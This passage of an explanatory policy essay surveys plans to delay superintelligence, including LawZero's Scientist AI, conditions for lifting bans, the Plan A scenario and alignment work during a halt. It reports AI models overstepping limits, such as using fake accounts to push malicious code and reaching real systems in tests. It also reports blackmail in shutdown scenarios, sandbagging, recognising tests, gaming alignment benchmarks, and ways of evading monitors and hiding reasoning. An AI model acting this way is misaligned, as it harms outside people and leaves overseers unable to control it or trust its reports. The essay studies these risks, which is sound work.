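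The 2026 paper makes the idea precise using a kind of symmetry. For example, an object might start at zero and move left or right at random, with published forecasts able to nudge it. If left and right were swapped everywhere in the future, a Predictor with no stake in the outcome should give the mirror image of its earlier answers. A Predictor that nudged the object towards a point five steps to the right would fail this test. The test can't detect every goal, though, because zero is its own mirror image, so a Predictor that nudged the object back towards zero would pass. The paper requires the training process to respect such symmetries, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

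Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

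They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the chatbot does severe, large-scale harm. If each misjudgement independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, the probability of all 10,000 happening would be 10^-20,000.

If a Predictor had a hidden goal, however, that goal would cause all of its errors, so they would not be independent. An innocent flaw, such as a failure to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, would also produce errors that are not independent. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the theorem does assume a limit on how much training favours dangerous Predictors, and the bound is reassuring only if both C and R are small.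 Nobody can compute either in practice. So the theorem shows what developers would have to establish, but how likely training is to produce a hidden goal remains an open question.

The 2025 paper adds that a theory with a hidden agenda would take longer to state. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely at the start, and working on a secret plan would use computing power that the system needed for accurate predictions. These are reasons to expect few hidden agendas, though the paper calls for more research on the threat.

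A system may also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. The Scientist AI would have to explain its predictions in plain statements, and training would penalise explanations that did not support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a neural network might encode beliefs that it cannot express in words.

### Predictions that change what they predict

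Even a system with no goals can affect events when people believe it. Suppose a Scientist AI announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail this month. Depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 5%. If it had announced 90%, they would have rushed to withdraw their money, and the chance would have been 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between them.

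In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has one correct answer, but publishing the answer could make it wrong as a forecast of what actually happens. The imagined situation must be consistent with the evidence. If it is impossible, probabilities conditional on it are undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective, so the guardrail would reject the question.

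The 2026 paper instead has the Predictor forecast what would follow from each possible announcement. Ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then uses written rules that people can audit to choose which answer to release. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the scaffold, rather than the Predictor, must therefore deal with cases where several forecasts are consistent, and aims for a tie-breaking method that leaves no discretion.

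Putting the choice of forecast in the scaffold doesn't make it neutral. For the bank, most people would want the forecast that avoids a panic. For an election, either forecast might help one of the candidates, so the system may have to give none. But people would make this choice openly and could argue about it, which they couldn't do if it depended on a hidden preference inside the Predictor.

### A predictor in a loop

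Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent with very little extra software. A program could ask it what a skilled hacker would do next to break into a network, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question, and repeat. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the record of the attack in each new question would serve as its memory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Under Aguirre's rules, which count a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so, a Scientist AI might not qualify as Tool AI for long.

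They would use another copy of the Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers, and would also rely on computer security and laws against misuse. They also see an advantage in keeping any agency in the scaffold, because auditors can read its code, whereas an ordinary AI agent's goals are somewhere among the model's billions of parameters.

These measures could work while a responsible organisation runs the system. But a thief who copied the Predictor could leave out the guardrail, and would then have the main component of a superintelligent agent. The proof in the 2026 paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. So a world with superhuman Scientist AI would need strict control over who could run it. MIRI would stop training long before that point, so its inspectors would have a less dangerous system to guard.

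### Whether agents will outcompete tools

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than LawZero. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might confine and use such a system, which they called an oracle. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Much of the early work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train one that never acquires any.

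The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete such systems. Businesses would prefer agents because they can act without waiting for a person. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than such systems, because agents can choose what data to learn from, which experiments to run, and how long to think about a problem.

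K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, without needing a single agent with broad goals of its own. Each service would have a limited task, and some could take actions.

Gwern's commercial prediction has held up well, since companies keep selling agents despite serious failures. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent cases in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together on goals that nobody had set. A Scientist AI that could only advise would be a poor substitute for an agent that completes the task itself.

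The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. The Scientist AI would also choose experiments and spend more time on difficult questions, but by fixed rules, such as picking the experiment likely to reveal the most. It would gain some of the benefits that Gwern attributes to agency without having a preference about the results. Only testing can settle whether it could match an agent that learns from its own successes and failures.

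Bengio and colleagues do not expect the Scientist AI to win the market unaided. They hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if it provides many of the same benefits more safely, and they propose using it as a guardrail for agents that companies build anyway. But they say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. If Gwern is right that agents learn better than systems that only predict, the guardrail will tend to be less capable than the agents it checks when people most need it.

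### What LawZero has built

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million, The Korea Times reports. In July 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia donated computing resources, with which LawZero (2026) plans to train and test the main parts of the Scientist AI at scale.

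Most of what LawZero has published about the Scientist AI is theory. Its publications include the 2026 safety paper and a non-technical overview, which describes the design as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. LawZero lists no paper that reports tests of a trained Scientist AI. When it announced the safety paper, LawZero said there was no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports this claim only under its assumptions, and it postpones most of the experiments needed to check them.

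LawZero has published experiments on ordinary language models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal signals of eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, while the models processed a particular sentence. The researchers either switched off some of the signals at random, a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. All eight models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, most could also learn to tell dropout from noise.

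Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model might use such signals to recognise that it is in training. A model with hidden goals could then behave well until its developers released it. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, but it makes good behaviour in training weaker evidence of safety. This gives some support to LawZero's attempt to prevent hidden goals from forming.

LawZero is currently working on a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian AI company Cohere, and may later offer a new model. The 2025 plan was to fine-tune an existing language model into an early guardrail, which would be quicker than starting from scratch. But such a model has already learned to imitate people, and the 2026 safety argument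 applies only to a Predictor that has not learned to do so. Such a guardrail might still catch many harmful actions, but its makers would have to show this by testing it, as with any other safety filter.

Bengio and colleagues have also proposed a way to test the theory behind the full system. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by accuracy, and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many, they would know the safety argument had failed for that design. The search might miss dangerous Predictors, however, so finding none would not rule them out.

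## What must be shown before superintelligence may be built

Aguirre, ControlAI and MIRI would all prohibit building superintelligence, but none commits to a permanent ban. Each plan therefore needs a lifting condition, something that must be shown before the prohibition may end. The best-known condition comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence petition of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

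An early count on the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right.

| Source | What somebody must show | Who would judge | Could anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Strong safety guarantees, scientific understanding, and institutions that can manage the risk | Humanity as a whole, by an unspecified procedure | Only with much better ways to prove what an AI will do |
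| *A Narrow Path* | A science of intelligence, a way to measure it, and AI that is safe by design | Presumably its international bodies | Measurement perhaps; safe design is an open problem |
| Scher and colleagues | Years of solved alignment problems, agreement that the methods work for ASI, controls on misuse, and one globally monitored project | Presumably the United States and China, each with a veto | Possibly, but the record would come from weaker AI |
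| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Scientists and the public, with nobody appointed to measure either | Only if people can control a superintelligence |

### Guarantees and measurements

In *The choice before us*, the last chapter of his essay, Aguirre says people could decide to go further with "strong safety guarantees" and after "a meaningful global dialogue". A guarantee in his sense includes a probability of failure, but he doesn't say how low that probability should be.

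Suppose governments settled on a maximum chance of failure of one in a thousand per test. If the chance of failure in each test is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. That is feasible for a car's brakes, but any test of a superintelligence could cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out, and a system that recognised the tests might behave well only while they lasted.

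The evidence for a guarantee would therefore have to come from theory. *Keep the Future Human* recommends an American "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI, which would include a large programme to prove that AI systems have particular features, such as an off-switch. But a proof can cover only what someone has defined. Engineers can define what it means for a program to stop when it receives a signal, but nobody has defined "safe and beneficial" precisely enough for a computer to check.

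ControlAI's demand for a science of intelligence is easier to test. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that nobody can predict what a given amount of computing power and data will produce. With such a science, developers could predict a model's abilities before training it, and inspectors could check the predictions afterwards. After enough correct predictions, a regulator would have good reason to trust the next one.

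Knowing how capable a system will be is not enough to make it safe. With a perfect measure of capability, a government might learn that a planned model would outthink all its engineers, but still not know whether the model would obey them. *A Narrow Path* also requires AI that is safe by design, which amounts to solving alignment if the system pursues its own goals. Even then, building superintelligence would need a further decision, because ControlAI's stated aim is transformative AI under human control.

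### A record of solved problems

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed list of conditions, though they describe the details as open to debate. They suggest that the halt could end once alignment research had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. A single project under global monitoring would then develop superintelligence with "due caution". World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues expect this to take years even if alignment proves easy.

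These plans don't specify which problems researchers would have to solve. In one possible exercise, one team would train a hidden goal into a model, and another would try to find and remove it without being told what it was. Researchers might also predict which kinds of training will make a model deceptive, then show that they can prevent the deception. A field that had done such things reliably for ten years would deserve much more trust than today's.

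That record would still come from AI weaker than superintelligence, and MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. An engineer who has built a hundred short bridges can design a longer one because the same physics applies to both. Alignment researchers would need a comparable theory that explained why their methods worked on weaker models and predicted when those methods would stop working. Without it, a long run of successes could give people false confidence. The agreement about methods is therefore the more important half of MIRI's condition, provided it rests on such a theory and not only on the record.

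### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement does not define who counts as a scientist for this purpose. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but they have the most to gain from approval. Governments could copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess the published evidence and governments approve the summary line by line. A panel on superintelligence would have a harder job because it would have no past superintelligence to study, whereas climate scientists can compare their models with past temperatures.

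Researchers were far from a consensus in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite. A later consensus might be mistaken, particularly if companies that wanted the prohibition lifted had paid for much of the research behind it.

Public support is easier to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' polling, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. But the polling measured support for the prohibition, not how many people would agree to lift it once scientists were satisfied. Some might refuse however good the evidence was, and the Statement allows this because it requires public support as well as scientists' agreement.

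By the time of any vote, many people might also be getting their political information from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo warned in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone noticing. A company that wanted permission to build superintelligence would have a motive to introduce such a bias. Public support would therefore mean little unless outsiders could check how developers had trained the AI that voters relied on.

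### How many governments can refuse

Aguirre wants "humanity as a whole" to decide, but doesn't say whether that means a vote of governments, a worldwide referendum or something else. The choice matters because every additional veto makes it harder to approve any system, whether dangerous or safe.

Suppose a design is safe, and each government independently has a 90% chance of recognising this. Two governments would both approve it 81% of the time, but ten would all approve it only 35% of the time. If the design is dangerous and each government has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, two would both approve it 4% of the time, and ten would all approve it about once in ten million times. In practice, governments would read the same research and make some of the same mistakes, so extra vetoes would protect people much less than these calculations imply.

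A member of MIRI's council could also use its veto for reasons unrelated to safety. A country behind in AI, for example, might prefer to keep the limits regardless of the evidence.

The prohibition could also end before anyone meets the condition. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. A government that believed a rival was a year from building ASI would be unlikely to wait for alignment researchers to meet the condition.

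### Plan A: a deadline of about 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors, 2026) also proposes delaying superintelligence, but its plan succeeds only if people eventually build an aligned one. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

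Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can audit, and take joint control of the supply of new ones. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and pause until researchers have solved alignment, around 2040 in the scenario.

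Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects researchers to deliver control first, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. AIs from several companies would monitor everything each AI does, while red teams would train other AIs to get past the monitors so that developers can fix the gaps. He thinks this can work for AI at human level, because a human expert can still judge whether its work is right.

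Researchers then make the AIs more honest through ordinary experiments, changing the training, examining the effects and trying again. They also remove faulty exercises, such as programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Developers keep the AIs reasoning in readable text, even if this takes more computing power and time than reasoning that people can't read, which is five times more efficient in Kokotajlo's example. The result is an AI with a strong aversion to lying, and textbooks that explain how training produced that aversion. Nobody can yet promise that the AI will stay honest in a situation unlike any that researchers have tested.

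Developers next put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do so in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking every year, although people would still have to check the results at human speed. The AIs might design a system that researchers could prove would always behave as intended. Otherwise they might build a chain of trust, in which each generation designs a more trustworthy successor.

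In the scenario, governments hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned. An AI would control the nuclear weapons, for instance, and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders would still make everyday policy. Superintelligence would have to meet an even higher standard. The AIs start building it soon after the handover, but Alexander writes that if they wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

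Under Plan A, AIs would make the final judgement that superintelligence was safe, whereas the conditions in the table leave that judgement to people. The plan's safety therefore depends on whether officials are right to trust the AIs at the handover. Kokotajlo says MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail before then, because officials will approve AIs that only seem aligned. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors accepted that making AIs good enough at philosophy for a handover "may be very difficult", and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

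Plan A allows the pause to continue if nobody finds a reliable solution, so on paper its condition for lifting the pause is about as open-ended as MIRI's. But the team behind it wants to finish within a decade or two, partly because treaties break down. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A member of the team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, in the comments on Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*.

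A 50% chance of collapse over ten years is about 7% a year, if the risk is constant. Officials who reached 2040 without a proof would face roughly that risk for each further year they waited, and a collapse could restart the race with far more computing power than before. They might reasonably approve an AI that they thought had a 5% chance of being misaligned. MIRI's condition requires superintelligence to be safe enough to build. Officials under Plan A would be under pressure to consider instead whether building it is safer than waiting, and the same evidence could meet that standard years before it met MIRI's.

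Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A, which is above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He defends it as the least bad plan he knows, and might support a complete shutdown if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable. He therefore disagrees with MIRI partly about how long governments can keep an agreement.

### Making people more intelligent first

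Plan A relies on AIs to do the research because human researchers may be too slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have favoured using a halt to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment themselves. The attraction is that enhanced people would still have recognisably human motives, so nobody would have to solve alignment before trusting them to work on it.

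Embryo selection is the route closest to present medicine. Parents who use IVF would choose the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the maximum gain, assuming that the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos would on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. Existing genetic scores are less accurate than the estimate assumes, so the real gain would be smaller. Editing many genes at once might achieve more, but nobody can yet do that safely.

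This kind of enhancement is slow. A child born in 2031 would be 25 in 2056, long after Plan A's date for superintelligence and probably after the end of ControlAI's 20 years, so this approach fits only an open-ended halt like MIRI's. Gene therapy or brain implants for adults would be quicker if they worked, but both are far more speculative. A human brain might also be copied into a computer and run faster than the original. Developing that soon would probably take powerful AI, which a halt would keep people from building.

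Enhanced researchers would also have to convince everyone else. If ordinary experts could not follow their solution, governments would have to take it on trust, much as they would under Plan A. Deciding whether to trust the researchers would probably be easier, because people have more experience judging other people than judging AIs, but a small group of unusually intelligent people could have interests of its own. Enhancement might produce a solution sooner without making it easier for governments to recognise one. Scher and colleagues do not include enhancement among their lifting conditions, so their treaty does not depend on it.

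### When a delay becomes a permanent ban

Aguirre calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable". If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that people will build superintelligence "controllably", and the Statement's prohibition would never end. *A Narrow Path* would have the same problem if ControlAI extended its requirement of human control to superintelligence. Aguirre's own condition is more flexible, because he allows that people might one day choose systems that are "less like tools" and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". People would then be giving up control deliberately, and would need a guarantee that the systems would treat them well.

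A condition can also be impossible to meet because of the evidence regulators demand. If they accepted only tests of an actual superintelligence, the prohibition would prevent anyone from producing the evidence needed to lift it. Regulators could avoid this by publishing, before anyone applies for approval, a list of the tests on weaker systems they would accept and the results required. None of the four conditions includes such a list yet, so people who expect the prohibition to last ten years and people who expect it to be permanent can support the same wording.

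A condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence. That is the right policy if superintelligence can never be safe, but a mistake if a safe design exists and the rules give nobody a way to recognise it. People would then lose whatever benefits superintelligence could have brought, without ever having decided to give them up.

The campaign group Stop AI asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, so nobody would have to define a proof of alignment or decide whether a company had supplied one. The other avoidance plans postpone the problem of aligning a superintelligence and require much stronger evidence of a solution than companies need today. A permanent ban would remove the problem, but only for as long as the ban lasted. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, so even people who want superintelligence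 never to exist have a reason to want somebody working on how to align it.

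## What alignment work remains while the limits hold

While a prohibition on superintelligence holds, nobody has to know how to give a superintelligence good goals. But developers still have to keep permitted systems honest and obedient, inspectors have to tell whether a new system exceeds the limits, and somebody has to get companies and governments to comply. The four plans handle this work differently.

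| Plan | Good goals for a superintelligence | Honest and obedient permitted systems | Measuring whether a system is over the line | Getting firms and states to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Postponed unless humanity as a whole chooses otherwise | Licences; the strictest requires alignment with human values | Ratings of autonomy, generality and intelligence, plus compute | Liability, licensing, controls built into chips |
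| A Narrow Path | Postponed; the aim is controllable AI below superintelligence | Developers argue that a model lacks certain abilities or won't use them | Safety cases, comparison with human workers, compute | Licences, criminal law, international bodies |
| MIRI's treaty | Postponed for as long as researchers need | Few rules on how existing models behave | Compute, plus checks on what chips are doing | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
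| Scientist AI | Replaced by training for honest prediction | A guardrail that checks other people's agents | Evidence that training has not produced hidden goals | Left to governments |

The limits postpone the question of what goals a superintelligence should have, which helps because a mistake there could be irreversible. The standard for permitted systems is lower. Aguirre wants tools to be controllable "at a level commensurate with their capability", so a scheduling assistant could be less reliable than an agent with access to a bank's servers. But small failure rates still add up. If an agent ignores an instruction once in 10,000 tasks and users give it ten million tasks a day, it will ignore 1,000 instructions a day.

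### Agents already in use

Some of the agents of 2026 have broken rules in ways that affected outsiders. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported one case from its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

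The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so ordinary users would probably see such behaviour far less often than one time in five. But the test shows that training alone did not keep the model within its instructions. If governments signed MIRI's draft treaty today, Mythos 5 would be permitted, because the draft lets people keep using existing models.

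Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The tests told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. That makes these cases harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later backed away from the letter, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

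Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. A regulator that held companies responsible for their agents' conduct would depend on searches like this one, in which a company's own model does most of the reviewing.

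Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

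Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

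This review helps the case for avoidance, since a cap on capability would preserve what METR's reviewers think is keeping the risk low. But their reassurance applies only to models about as capable as those of July 2026. A plan that let permitted systems become much more capable would need better evidence of alignment than Anthropic has offered.

### Training that carries over to new situations

Better training can make agents behave better, though researchers don't yet know how far the improvement extends. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes did something unethical to protect themselves or reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured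 how often it acted unethically in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The rates below are averages over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
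| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little until they included the reasons for it. The most efficient training used conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and asked the AI for advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

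Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the tests cut blackmail to nearly zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. It had learned to pass the tests without losing the underlying fault, which made the fault harder to find.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of this training consisted of chat, which was enough while people mostly used the models to chat, but it didn't cover situations that arose once the models were using tools. The models seem to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

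In December the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account of such work in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for exceptions. Testing mostly small and medium-sized models, they found a few methods that generalize better than the obvious one. They also report that Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, in which case the methods did not prevent what AISI observed.

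A halt would make this kind of work easier in one respect, because developers could spend years finding and fixing faults in the same models. At present, a new generation of models may be able to do things that its safety training never covered. Developers would still meet surprises during a halt, because users would keep connecting old models to new software.

### Tests that a model can fail on purpose

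To ban a dangerous ability, regulators need a test that detects it even when a model hides it. If a model breaks into a test network, inspectors know that it can hack. If it fails, it may be unable to hack, the inspectors may have given it poor instructions, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose one in ten of the models that companies submit has a forbidden ability, and a test catches 95% of the models that have the ability and try their best. A model that the test clears then has about a 0.6% chance of having the ability. If half of the models with the ability hold back and escape detection, the chance rises to about 5.5%, ten times as high.

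Inspectors can try to prevent a model from hiding an ability by training it on the forbidden task before they test it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made models hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the ability out without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough. But the researchers warned that the method may be unreliable for models whose hidden skill exceeds that of any human demonstrator, which are the models that avoidance plans most need to catch.

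Testing for obedience is harder still, because inspectors must find out what a model will do as well as what it can do, and the model may recognise the test. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over the possibility that the model recognised its tests. The same doubt came up after the AISI incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

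Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to directly monitor the activity inside a model.

Automated AI research is one of the abilities ControlAI and MIRI most want to catch early, and inspectors may struggle to tell when a model has it. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the conclusion inadequately supported. By August Anthropic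 had changed its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For this second review, Anthropic gave METR a great deal of private data. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. A regulator with legal powers could overcome that problem, but it would still face uncertainty about what the evidence means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

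Measuring training compute avoids the problem of sandbagging, because a model can't reduce the number of operations used to train it by performing badly on tests. This is a strong argument for the way MIRI sets its limits. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed limit allows stronger models as algorithms improve. Officials would therefore still need capability tests to decide whether to lower the limit.

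A company might spoil such tests without meaning to cheat. If it trained its models on examples resembling a published test, it could get the same misleading improvement that Anthropic got with Sonnet 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game today's alignment benchmarks. A regulator would probably have to keep some of its tests secret and replace them often.

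### Alignment research without stronger models

Under MIRI's treaty, researchers could study existing models but could not train much stronger ones without an exemption. People disagree about whether researchers could still make progress on alignment.

Much of the recent work did not need the newest models. Kutasov and colleagues used older ones partly because those models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it. The best training set was also small, at three million tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training a trillion-parameter model on it would take about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than one five-hundredth of what MIRI would let anyone use without approval.

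Theoretical work on systems such as Scientist AI needs even less computing power. Much about existing models also remains unexplained. For example, Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents teach a model Claude's constitution better than conversations do. Anthropic has also had AI agents try to repair ten alignment failures in existing models. It calls the results "early positive signals", though it has not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

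The treaty could still hinder alignment research, because it would restrict research that makes general AI more capable, and alignment research sometimes does that. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI do what people wanted, but it also helped make chatbots successful products. MIRI's technical body would have to decide whether to allow the next such method as safety research or forbid it for making AI more capable.

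The opposing view is that the most important failures will appear only in stronger systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but is very worried about future ones. Recent experience somewhat supports this worry. Researchers who had only chatbots could not have observed how models would behave with tools, and those who had only Sonnet 4 could not have studied unwritten reasoning as capable as that of Mythos 5.2.

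But access to stronger models would not remove the hardest problem. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs, where an AI has no real chance of going rogue successfully, from dangerous inputs, where it does. Researchers can experiment only on the safe ones. Carlsmith proposes first making sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs and is not faking good behaviour there. Researchers would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could justifiably expect it to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. Finally, those instructions would have to rule out going rogue. A developer with the newest model would still have to predict behaviour on dangerous inputs from behaviour on safe ones, although a stronger model might narrow the gap between them.

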